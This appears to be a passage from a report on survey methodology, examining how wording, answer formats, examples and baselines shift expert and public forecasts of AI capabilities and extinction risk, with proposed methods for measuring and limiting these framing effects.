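The largest effect of this kind comes from a 2023 report by FRI on the risk of human extinction. In a tournament the year before, FRI had asked superforecasters and experts to estimate this risk. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 1% and 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, and later went back to the same group with a different version of the questions:

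| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | None | Ten, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million) |
| Form of answer | Percentage | "1 in X" |
| Median for human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second estimate for AI is 600,000 times smaller than the first. Yet the original 2% had looked reasonable, because it fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

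Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, discusses the result in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks that people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked by a journalist how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and put the chance at about 15%. Someone who believes only that extinction is unlikely still has to give a number, and may look to the question for a sense of which numbers count as small.

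FRI changed both the examples and the answer format, so the comparison can't show which change lowered the estimates. One commenter on the announcement suspected the "1 in X" format, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with events like elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed testing two more versions. One would give the same rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would keep the "1 in X" format but list common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples are responsible, only the version with rare events should produce tiny estimates.

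FRI's follow-up suggests the examples matter. When the team removed the rarest ones, several people gave the lowest number still on the list. Karger says they may be badly miscalibrated, or may only have meant that the risk is very low. Either way, their exact number depended on the list, not on anything they knew about AI.

The same people also answered both versions, so the experiment was not a split ballot. Any wish to be consistent would have made the gap smaller. But when a survey team asks for the same estimate again and adds a list of tiny probabilities, people may infer that their first answer was too high.

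Public estimates of AI risk also vary between surveys, though much less. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, earlier found that American respondents gave a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, even though the most common answer was about 1%. Differences in samples and wording could plausibly explain why this median is seven times FRI's original 2%, but could hardly explain a factor of 600,000.

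### Would experts move as much?

As of Karger's September 2024 interview, FRI had not tried the second version on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but said a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the second version divided the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 1,000 and the AI experts' 3% by 10,000, both medians would be around one in 300,000, and the disagreement between the groups would nearly disappear.

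AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI respondents who write 5% mean something far smaller, arguing that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would round to 0% or 1%. This isn't fully convincing, because the college graduates' median for extinction from all causes fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, so some people who write 5% will probably accept a tiny number when a survey suggests one. AI Impacts's better argument is that many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and they are unlikely to have meant one in a million.

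AI Impacts also argues that people who think about AI risk for longer should come across other rare events and lower their estimates. In the ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. But people who worry about AI are more likely to think about it, which could hide a downward effect of thinking about it for longer.

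In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3% over several months in which they debated with superforecasters and followed the news. So argument and new information can change expert estimates, but we can't infer from this how a list of odds would affect them.

The effect matters less for most questions about what AI can do. A respondent who gives a 50% chance that agents will be able to do a task by 2030 has no reason to switch to one in a million after reading about lightning. Low probabilities appear in some capability surveys, such as in estimates of the chance of FAOL within 20 years. But if half the respondents changed their answer from 2% to one in a million, the average would fall by only one percentage point, which would barely affect the date at which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

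The same change would matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how likely it is that an agent will soon be able to do something dangerous. A regulator might act on a 2% chance but ignore a one-in-a-million chance.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard cites the result to argue that wording could also have biased LEAP's scenario question. Murphy replied that the experiment shows a problem with measuring low probabilities, which he distinguishes from framing in general. He accepted that framing matters in surveys and said LEAP would include tests of it. His distinction seems right about the size of the effect. LEAP's slowest scenario could still act as an anchor, but an answer of 28% has far less room to move than six orders of magnitude.

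### Three ways to ask about extinction

The ESPAI's three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or disempowerment provide evidence from AI researchers themselves. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
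| Future AI advances | Within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Adding the time limit left the median at 5%. The mean was 1.8 points lower, but random groups with the same views would differ by that much about one time in eleven. Respondents may have overlooked the limit, or may think nearly all the risk falls within the next century. The second explanation is consistent with the survey's forecast of HLMI by 2047.

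Some people do distinguish sharply between time periods. In a later FRI project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The sceptics gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but a 30% chance of causing extinction or another very bad outcome within 1,000 years. The longer question covered more outcomes, which accounts for some of the increase. Even so, the ESPAI doesn't show that time limits are irrelevant. A version with a ten-year limit would show whether its respondents pay attention to the clause.

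Naming loss of control in the question doubled the median from 5% to 10%, even though it describes a narrower event. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% was only weak evidence of an inconsistency. The means are stronger evidence, because they differed by 3.2 points, and a gap that large would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey found the same medians and also a higher mean for loss of control (20.5%, compared with 15.7%).

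The median answer was 10% for the question about loss of control and 5% for the general question, but this doubling makes the effect look larger than it was. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. About 51% of those asked about loss of control gave at least 10%, compared with 47% for the general question. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, was about a fifth higher for loss of control.

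Support theory offers a possible explanation. Someone asked about "future AI advances" may think of chatbots and medical research, and only later, if at all, of systems that escape human control. The narrower question names that possibility. The theory usually predicts that a list of parts will seem more probable than the whole, not that a single part will. But if the general description doesn't bring loss of control to mind, that part can have more support than the whole.

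Respondents may also have misread the question about control. They had to estimate the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction", and a hurried reader could assume the inability and estimate only whether it would lead to extinction. That would be a misunderstanding rather than a framing effect. A survey team could check by adding a note to the question that people who expect humans to stay in control should answer 0%. If the mean then fell below 16.2%, misreading had probably raised the original estimate.

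### Listing the other outcomes

Everyone who completed the survey was also asked to divide 100% among several kinds of long-run outcome from HLMI, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was given as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, well below the 14.4% to 19.4% for extinction or disempowerment.

The low figure is odd, because "extremely bad" covers both extinction and other disasters. Respondents also had to assume that HLMI will exist, which should, if anything, raise the risk. In support theory, listing the alternatives to an event adds to their support and so lowers the probability assigned to the event. A respondent who has to assign a percentage to good and neutral outcomes has less left for disaster than one asked only about disaster.

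The 2022 results make this explanation less certain. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 14% that year, only slightly below the 15.7% for the general extinction question. If listing the outcomes lowers the estimate, it should have done so in both years. Question order may also matter, since respondents reached the extinction question at the end of the survey, after answering other questions about AI.

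### One more example of safety research

Adding examples doesn't always change answers. The ESPAI's definition of AI safety research gave four examples, one of them about long-term existential risks. Some respondents also saw a fifth, about bias, and they gave such research almost the same priority as the others did (*d* = −0.03, *p* = 0.564).

The survey had 1,329 respondents, so it could have missed a true difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, but probably not one much larger than 0.15. The null result is therefore informative. Someone might have expected a familiar problem such as bias to attract support from researchers who find existential risk far-fetched.

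The effect was small probably because four examples had already given respondents an idea of what safety research is, and because the new one didn't suggest any particular answer. Respondents also chose from a short list of options, so a slight change in opinion would often leave their answer the same. In FRI's experiment, by contrast, the examples were probabilities, and respondents could choose any number. A fairer comparison would be a version of the safety question with no examples, or with only the one about bias.

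### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

A more typical reference figure is the current record on a test of agents. In its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 1.5 hours as the baseline when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

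On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median was already too low, and a 10% increase would take the record past the experts' median, with more than seven months of the year left.

Forecasts like these could come from anchoring, if respondents started from 1.5 hours and didn't move far enough, or from ordinary extrapolation. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months. That is almost the same rate as between 2019 and 2025, when METR's 50% time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. An expert who applied this long-run trend to the baseline would have given roughly the median answer without being anchored in any harmful sense. Someone who expected a doubling every four months would have said more than six hours.

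At the pace implied by all three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026, agents would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours before the end of 2027. But when the survey asked about eight-hour tasks, each group's median answer was 2028 or later. The baseline may have kept short-term forecasts close to the recent trend but had less influence on longer-term ones. Respondents may also expect progress to slow, or they may answer differently when asked for a year instead of a number of hours. Since these are medians of separate questions, they needn't describe any one person's beliefs.

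It's also unclear how many respondents had the baseline in mind. FRI doesn't say in its account of the results whether the survey showed it to them, though some would have known it anyway. Even if everyone saw it, there was no comparison group without it. One surprising model can also make a sensible forecast look too cautious. The record also depends on when METR tests each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that results may come some time after a release and that METR may skip some models. A low forecast could therefore partly reflect expected delays.

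To test for anchoring, a survey team could tell all respondents the current record, then randomly assign each of them a number, such as 2 hours or 20 hours, and ask whether the record at the end of the year will be above or below it. Respondents would then give their own forecasts. If those who saw 20 hours gave higher forecasts, the number must have acted as an anchor, because it carried no information. Withholding the record from some respondents would instead test how much knowing it helps.

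Showing respondents the odds of rare events has changed their answers enormously, at least among college graduates and when combined with a new answer format. Naming loss of control has changed researchers' answers modestly, and listing alternative outcomes may have changed them too. Adding a 100-year limit or a fifth example of safety research had no clear effect, and nobody has isolated the effect of a baseline on forecasts of agents. This pattern suggests that added material matters most when it supplies a number to respondents who have none of their own. Many AI researchers probably lack such a number for the risk of extinction, and fewer lack one for the abilities of next year's coding agents.

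## Methods for measuring and limiting framing effects

A split ballot can measure a framing effect but can't remove it. If different versions of a question produce different results, the survey team still has to choose which result to publish or find a way to combine them. Other methods are meant to prevent the difference, for example by catching misreadings before the survey starts.

### Split ballots and sample size

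A split ballot tests only the differences its designers thought of. Every version of the ESPAI's extinction question asks for a percentage, and none lists the odds of rare events, so the results can't show how such a list would affect AI researchers' answers.

One split ballot can test several features at once. Suppose a team wants to know why FAOL dates are so late and suspects three features of the question: the series of jobs that comes before it, the lack of an assumption that science continues undisrupted, and the inclusion of physical work. The team could write eight versions, one for each combination of these features. With 800 respondents, each version would get only 100 answers, but the team could test each feature by comparing the 400 people whose version had it with the 400 whose version didn't.

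The number of respondents a team needs depends on how much individual answers vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

respondents. If the team wants to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two versions of a question about an AI agent, the formula gives:

| Type of answer | Standard deviation | Respondents per version |
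|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that vary as much as the ESPAI's extinction estimates | 25 points | 98 |
| Probabilities that vary as much as its estimates for HLMI within 20 years | 35 points | 192 |
| Yes or no, with about half answering yes | 50 points | 392 |

Grace and colleagues report standard deviations of 22 to 26 points for extinction. The 35-point figure for HLMI is a rough estimate from the range of answers, but it's probably the better guide because opinions about agents also vary widely. With that figure, the team would need 384 answers in total, or about 3,800 invitations at the 10% response rate of the latest ESPAI. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as many.

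Randomly splitting the 1,334 Anthropic staff whom Sacher and colleagues polled between two wordings could have revealed a difference of about 5 points in probabilities or 8 points in yes-or-no answers. But if a lab asks only the 20 engineers who know a new agent best, two groups of ten can reliably reveal only differences of at least about 44 points in probabilities. If five out of ten said yes to one version of a yes-or-no question and nine out of ten to the other, chance would still be a plausible explanation (*p* = 0.14). The poll may accurately record how those 20 people answer one wording, but it can't show whether another wording would have changed the result.

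### Test interviews

Test interviews, in which people think aloud as they answer, let a survey team fix confusing questions before sending out the full survey. They can find problems that a split ballot misses, since both versions of a question may contain the same misleading word and get the same wrong answers.

A few interviews can miss a common misreading. If one respondent in ten misreads a question, eight interviews have a 57% chance of including at least one such person, and 20 have an 88% chance. Samples this small also give only a rough idea of how common the misreading is.

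The ESPAI team developed its 2016 questions in interviews with machine-learning researchers, but at least one of those questions may still have confused respondents in 2023. It asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of some input, such as funding or data. Grace and colleagues got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question.

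### Keeping the format, the wording or the people the same

Giving each respondent only one answer format limits confusion and makes their answers about different milestones easier to compare. If the format makes all of a person's dates too late, the order of the milestones may still be right. But using one format doesn't make the dates more accurate, and researchers don't learn what the person would have said in the other format.

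Repeating a question word for word in every round rules out new wording as the reason for a change in the answers. But any framing effect stays in the results, and the trend is reliable only if that effect stays about the same size. Some evidence suggests that it does. In 2016, the expected wait for HLMI was about 29% shorter in the fixed-probabilities format than in the other format, and in 2023 it was half as long. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), falls in between. The paper describes the waits in the fixed-probabilities format as 57% shorter, but its coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to about 43%. The estimates are imprecise enough that a constant reduction of a little under half would fit all three surveys. The 2019 result also wouldn't be statistically significant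 after a correction for the number of variables in the analysis.

Repeating a question word for word preserves old mistakes, such as the 40-year option in the HLMI question, but changing it can make the answers impossible to compare. For individual milestones, Zhang and colleagues replaced the 2016 survey's time horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years with 1, 5 and 10 years, so they couldn't compare the raw fixed-years answers of people who had taken both surveys.

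The earlier survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, while the later one asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. This change interfered less with comparing the surveys, because the new wording should only make dates later. It therefore can't explain why the dates were earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered. If the dates had been later, it would have been impossible to tell whether the new wording or a change in opinion was responsible.

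A survey team can update a question more safely by giving half of the respondents the old version and half the new one for one round. Grace and colleagues did this with two questions in 2023. If the answers match, the team can drop the old version, and if they don't, it knows roughly how large a break to expect in the trend.

Even with identical wording, two surveys may attract different people. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and asked them again about HLMI, using the original definition and years. They received 84 replies and could match usable answers from 49 people across the two surveys. For these 49, the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

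Matching helps because comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones cancels out lasting differences between optimists and pessimists. If people's answers in the two years correlated at 0.6, 49 matched people would measure the change as precisely as two separate surveys of about 120 people each. With the same correlation, a small lab testing two wordings could detect a 10-point difference with about 77 people instead of 384 by asking everyone both versions some weeks apart, in random order, provided they don't remember their first answers.

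People who answer a second time may differ from those who don't. Of those who answered again, 14% had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who didn't answer again, and researchers who studied in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. Zhang and colleagues found a significant change among the matched respondents who had answered in the fixed-years format (*p* = 0.03) but not among those who had answered in the other format (*p* = 0.86). The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that the format affects how opinions change.

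The matched group still helps in interpreting the rest of the survey. New respondents in 2019 put the 50% date at 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for 2016 with the same method. But the new respondents had an easier definition, under which machines only have to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the similar dates could hide a shift towards later expectations. The 49 people who saw the original definition did shift towards later dates, although chance could explain this.

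### Averaging the two formats

The ESPAI team deals with the effect of answer format by giving both formats equal weight. The constant-chance curves with medians of 17 and 34 years show what this does to the 2023 forecast for HLMI. The average of the two curves is

probability within *t* years = 1 − ½ (0.5^(*t*/17) + 0.5^(*t*/34))

If *x* = 0.5^(*t*/34), then 0.5^(*t*/17) = *x*², and the average reaches 50% when *x*² + *x* = 1. The solution is *x* ≈ 0.618, which gives *t* ≈ 23.6 years. Counting from October 2023, that is 2047, the same year as the published forecast.

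The simplified curves also match the published forecast at 20%, which both reach in 2031. The match is less close in later years. According to Adamczewski, the simplified curves reach 80% in 2081, and the published curve reaches it in 2110.

Other weights would have produced other headlines from the same answers:

| Weight on the fixed-probabilities format | Years until a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
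| 100% | 17 | 2040 |
| 75% | 19.9 | 2043 |
| 50% | 23.6 | 2047 |
| 25% | 28.3 | 2052 |
| 0% | 34 | 2057 |

Equal weights are a reasonable default, but there is no evidence that 2047 is more accurate than 2043 or 2052. The result also depends on what is averaged, because averaging the two medians instead of the two curves gives 25.5 years, or 2049.

Averaging the results from the two formats protects against relying entirely on the worse one. Suppose respondents would put HLMI 25 years away if the format had no influence. The average would then be wrong by less than two years, and each format alone by eight or nine. But both formats may be biased in the same direction. If the uninfluenced answer were 12 years, the average would be almost 12 years too late, while the fixed-probabilities format would be only five.

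### Showing respondents what their answers imply

A survey could also let respondents resolve the inconsistency themselves. For example, someone in the fixed-years format might give HLMI a 15% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. A constant-chance curve with a median of 40 years fits these answers closely. The survey program could show the respondent that this curve implies a 10% chance within about 6 years and a 90% chance only after about 130 years, then ask whether they want to change any answers.

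Adamczewski notes that ESPAI respondents typed numbers into text fields and never saw the curves the team later fitted to them. If they had, some would probably have noticed that their curve didn't represent their views. Showing respondents their curves would catch misreadings, such as giving three probabilities that wrongly add up to 100, as well as forecasts with distant consequences the respondent hadn't considered.

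The program's numbers could act as anchors, especially for people without firm opinions. The gamma curves that the ESPAI team uses would mislead respondents whose answers they fit badly, so the program would need a curve that passes through all three points. The team should also save people's original answers, because answers revised to be consistent no longer measure the framing effect. If the forecasts from the two formats moved close together after revision, that would suggest the gap came from answers people hadn't thought through, though the forecasts could still be inaccurate.

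### How strong the ESPAI's methods are

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace argues that the survey's methods are much stronger than is typical for surveys of AI researchers. As evidence, she cites the test interviews, the nearly identical questions, the several framings and the invitations to every author the team could reach. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace compares this with a larger 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and co-authors, which had a 4% response rate.

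Much of the defence of these surveys concerns who responds. Critics suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to take part. Grace replies that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that the median wasn't produced by people especially worried about AI, but it doesn't show whether the question wording produced it.

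Grace concedes more about wording, listing the inconsistency of experts' predictions across framings first among the survey's most serious limitations. Her remedy is to ask in several ways and see which conclusions hold under all of them. The median answer was at least 5% on each of the survey's four questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes, so that conclusion doesn't depend on which of the four is used. It could still depend on something they share, such as asking for a percentage.

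*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) criticises AI surveys more generally. It reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI, and 38 reported no testing of the study materials. One paper reported several rounds of the same survey, and one mentioned registering its plans in advance. The ESPAI does well by these standards, since its team has tested questions, run four rounds, published the questionnaire and preregistered the 2023 analysis. The review didn't cover surveys of experts, so it can't show whether the ESPAI is unusual among them.

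Tahaei and colleagues also object that a survey's designers choose its concepts and respondents can only answer in those terms. They want the people being surveyed to help design the questions. This objection applies more directly to the ESPAI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* explains that the ESPAI team based its definition of HLMI on an earlier survey and made it more demanding. If AI researchers don't normally think about machines doing "every task", all versions of the question that use the phrase share the problem, and a split ballot between them won't reveal it.

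People in different countries may also read the same words differently. While preparing a pilot survey, Tahaei and colleagues learned that people in Japan might take "stories" about AI to mean factual events or gossip. ESPAI respondents who studied in Asia may expect HLMI sooner because they are more optimistic, but test interviews in several countries could check whether they also understand the question differently.

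### Naming a test, a date and a budget

A survey team can make a question less ambiguous by stating the success rate an agent must reach and how much money and human help it may use. Experts may still disagree later about whether an agent has met the standard. The team can settle this by naming a benchmark, a score and a date in the question, or by leaving the decision to a panel. These steps don't stop respondents from overstating small probabilities or being swayed by a number in the question.

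When a question names a specific test, the forecast also depends partly on who attempts that test, if anyone does. In 2016, researchers expected AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds within a few years. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it still hadn't, but that most winners of the annual AI competition came from academic labs with limited computing power. They thought the milestone might already be feasible if a large company tried. For several language milestones, such as writing a good history essay, they knew of nobody who had run the relevant test on recent models.

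Tests can also stop being useful before the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues say that systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into training data. If a survey about 2030 names a benchmark from 2026, that benchmark may therefore no longer distinguish good agents from mediocre ones by 2030.

It can also be hard to tell which score matters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They had estimated this from METR's time horizon, but they say it is unclear what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now also use AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Two experts could agree on when agents will reach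 a 100-hour time horizon and still disagree by years about when companies could do without engineers.

### Rewriting a vague question

Consider the question "How soon will AI agents be able to do a small company's bookkeeping?" A more precise version might be:

> On 1 December 2028, an accountants' institute will test every AI bookkeeping agent then on public sale. Each agent will get one month's records from each of 50 small companies, with ordinary accounting software and no human help, and may cost up to $100 per company. An agent passes a company if two accountants find no error that changes the company's profit or tax by more than 1%. How likely is it that at least one agent will pass 45 or more of the 50 companies?

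Each change settles something and has a cost:

| Change | What it settles | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents "on public sale" | Whether unreleased systems count | A lab may have a capable agent that it doesn't sell |
| A date and a probability instead of "how soon" | The form of the answer | One answer gives only one point on the respondent's curve, and the format may still bias it |
| 45 of 50 companies | The success rate | A mediocre agent may pass by luck |
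| $100 and no human help | The resources | An agent that costs $150 fails, even if a bookkeeper costs more |
| Two accountants and a 1% limit | How good the work must be and who decides | Some errors matter without changing profit or tax, such as crediting a payment to the wrong customer |
| One month's records | The amount of work | The test leaves out most of what a bookkeeper does over a year |

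Luck can strongly affect whether an agent passes. An agent that handles 85% of companies correctly has a 22% chance of passing by getting at least 45 out of 50 right. If ten such agents took the test and their luck were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 92%. The real figure would be lower because all the agents face the same companies, but testing the winner again on 50 new companies would be a sensible precaution.

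The new question is also much longer, so respondents may skim it and miss a condition. Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that were important, that respondents could easily understand and that could plausibly be checked against events, but found that they couldn't achieve all three at once.

The most serious drawback is that the test covers only a single month of records. An agent could pass it and still fail to notice that a supplier has stopped sending invoices, so a forecast of 60% might be weak evidence of whether companies could do without a bookkeeper.

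A follow-up question can recover some of what the narrow one leaves out: "If an agent passes, how likely is it that a typical small company could rely on it for a year without a bookkeeper?" Someone who gives an agent a 60% chance of passing and answers 30% to the follow-up sees an 18% chance that an agent will pass and also be good enough for the real job. The follow-up is vaguer and harder to settle, but it shows how much the respondent thinks passing the test would mean, and the survey team can still score the first answer.

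## What framing effects imply for forecasts of agents' abilities

However precisely a survey team words a question, the answers will still depend partly on how it asks. A sceptic could conclude that expert forecasts of agents are worthless, in three steps:

1. Experts give very different answers to logically equivalent questions.
2. People with a stable forecast would give matching answers, so experts have no stable forecast.
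3. Answers from people without a stable forecast carry no information about what AI will be able to do.

The first step holds for HLMI, which respondents put twice as far away in the fixed-years format as in the fixed-probabilities format. It doesn't hold for every milestone, since Dreksler and colleagues found that format had no significant effect on forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience. The larger gap between HLMI and FAOL supports the argument only if the two are the same event.

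The second step assumes that people either have a stable forecast or have none. Someone who has never settled on a date for HLMI may still be confident that it is more than five years away and less than a century. The question format could then move their answer from 17 years to 34, but not to 2 or 300.

Respondents also distinguish clearly between milestones. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of building a payment website within about 5 years, replicating a machine-learning study within 12 and automating all occupations within 93. A question format that doubled or halved every wait would change all of these dates, but the payment website would still come decades before the automation of all occupations.

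Answers to an identically worded question can also stay the same for years. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and the median answer was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. When they asked about within 30 years of HLMI, the median was 80% each time. This is only modest evidence of stable beliefs, because people might choose 20% and 80% as round numbers for "unlikely" and "likely".

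The third step of the sceptic's argument confuses consistency with accuracy. Someone who thinks that every milestone, from folding laundry to performing surgery, is exactly 20 years away will answer both formats consistently while knowing nothing about AI. Inconsistent answers can still carry information, just as two thermometers that differ by three degrees can both show that today is warmer than yesterday. The argument therefore fails as a proof. Finding out how much information the answers carry requires comparing earlier forecasts with events.

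### The survey team's reply

Grace and colleagues accept that framing effects are a reason to doubt their forecasts. They add that respondents disagree so widely that few can be close to the truth. They still defend the forecasts, because averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate and because AI researchers know the technology and its history unusually well.

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities format. Given how widely their answers varied, the median wait for a group of that size would shift by chance by only about 8% either way. Ten times as many respondents would reduce this to less than 3%, but the median wait in the other format would still be twice as long.

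Knowing the technology should help, but probably more with some questions than others. A researcher who builds agents can judge whether better scaffolding would fix a particular failure, but that experience is much less useful for forecasts about 2060. The survey team describes its participants as experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Forecasts based on explicit models instead of opinions are no more settled. Those listed by Grace and colleagues have 50% dates ranging from 2052 to after 3000. Some of that range arises because the models forecast different events, but much of it must come from the models' assumptions. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the answer format.

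The team concludes that its forecasts are one useful source among several. That seems right, but a reader can't tell from this how much weight to give the forecasts.

### Changes of opinion under the same wording

The best defence of the surveys is that a framing effect should largely cancel out when a team repeats a question word for word. The combined 2022 forecast put HLMI in 2060, 37 years after the 2023 survey. In that survey, even the question format that produced later dates put HLMI only 34 years away.

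This comparison understates the change because the 2022 figure includes the fixed-probabilities format, which gives earlier dates. If the fixed-years format also doubled the wait in 2022, the combined wait of 38 years from 2022 implies, under the constant-chance assumption, about 55 years in the fixed-years format and 27 in the fixed-probabilities format. The waits would then have fallen from 55 years to 34 and from 27 to 17. The second drop, of 10 years, is close to the 12 years that the team measured among fixed-probabilities respondents.

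Several things besides a change of opinion could have moved the date:

- **More venues.** The 2023 survey added four, but respondents from the new venues gave almost the same date for HLMI as the others, with a difference of about three months.
- **Where respondents studied.** Even if nobody in 2022 had studied in Asia and everybody in 2023 had, the earlier dates from that group would explain only about 11 of the 13 years.
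- **Answers of "never".** In 2022 the team replaced these with the latest year that anyone else gave, and in 2023 with 100 million years. This change could only make the 2023 date later.
- **People who gave up.** In 2022, 27% of respondents didn't finish the survey, compared with 5% in 2023. They would need to hold very unusual views to matter much.

So researchers probably did change their minds, but it is harder to say whether they had good reasons. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, despite great progress in language models, and then by 13 years in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers may have been reacting to publicity as well as to evidence.

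The changes for individual milestones suggest that publicity wasn't the only reason forecasts moved earlier. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates, the date for a bestselling novel moved about six years earlier, while the dates for truck driving and publishable mathematical theorems hardly moved. General excitement should have affected all three, whereas a chatbot that writes well is mainly evidence about the novel. Seven of the 32 tasks in both surveys moved by more than chance would easily explain, all to earlier dates.

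A real change can still look larger than it was. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the ESPAI's general extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI progress than ESPAI respondents. Their median forecasts were:

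| Question | Figure when people answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
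| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, given how fast the scores were rising, but the FrontierMath result was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

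Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five tests, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it. For revenue, only 58% did, so the revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the others, but their forecasts were no more accurate (*p* = 0.39). Being right about next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about HLMI.

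### A five-year forecast that came true in weeks

LEAP's experts were less accurate when forecasting scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* surveyed them between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

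The miss is real but less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would get at least five right in about one attempt in 20. Several models took the test and the highest score counts, which makes a lucky result more likely. A reader of the institute's post also noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two to that total.

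### Judging the 2023 milestones early

Some of the ESPAI's more ambitious milestones are close to what agents now attempt. The constant-chance assumption gives a rough idea of how surprising it would be if AI had reached them by October 2026:

| Milestone in the 2023 survey | Wait for a 50% chance | Implied chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 12 years | 16% |
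| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 19 years | 10% |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 years | 9% |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematical problem | 27 years | 7% |

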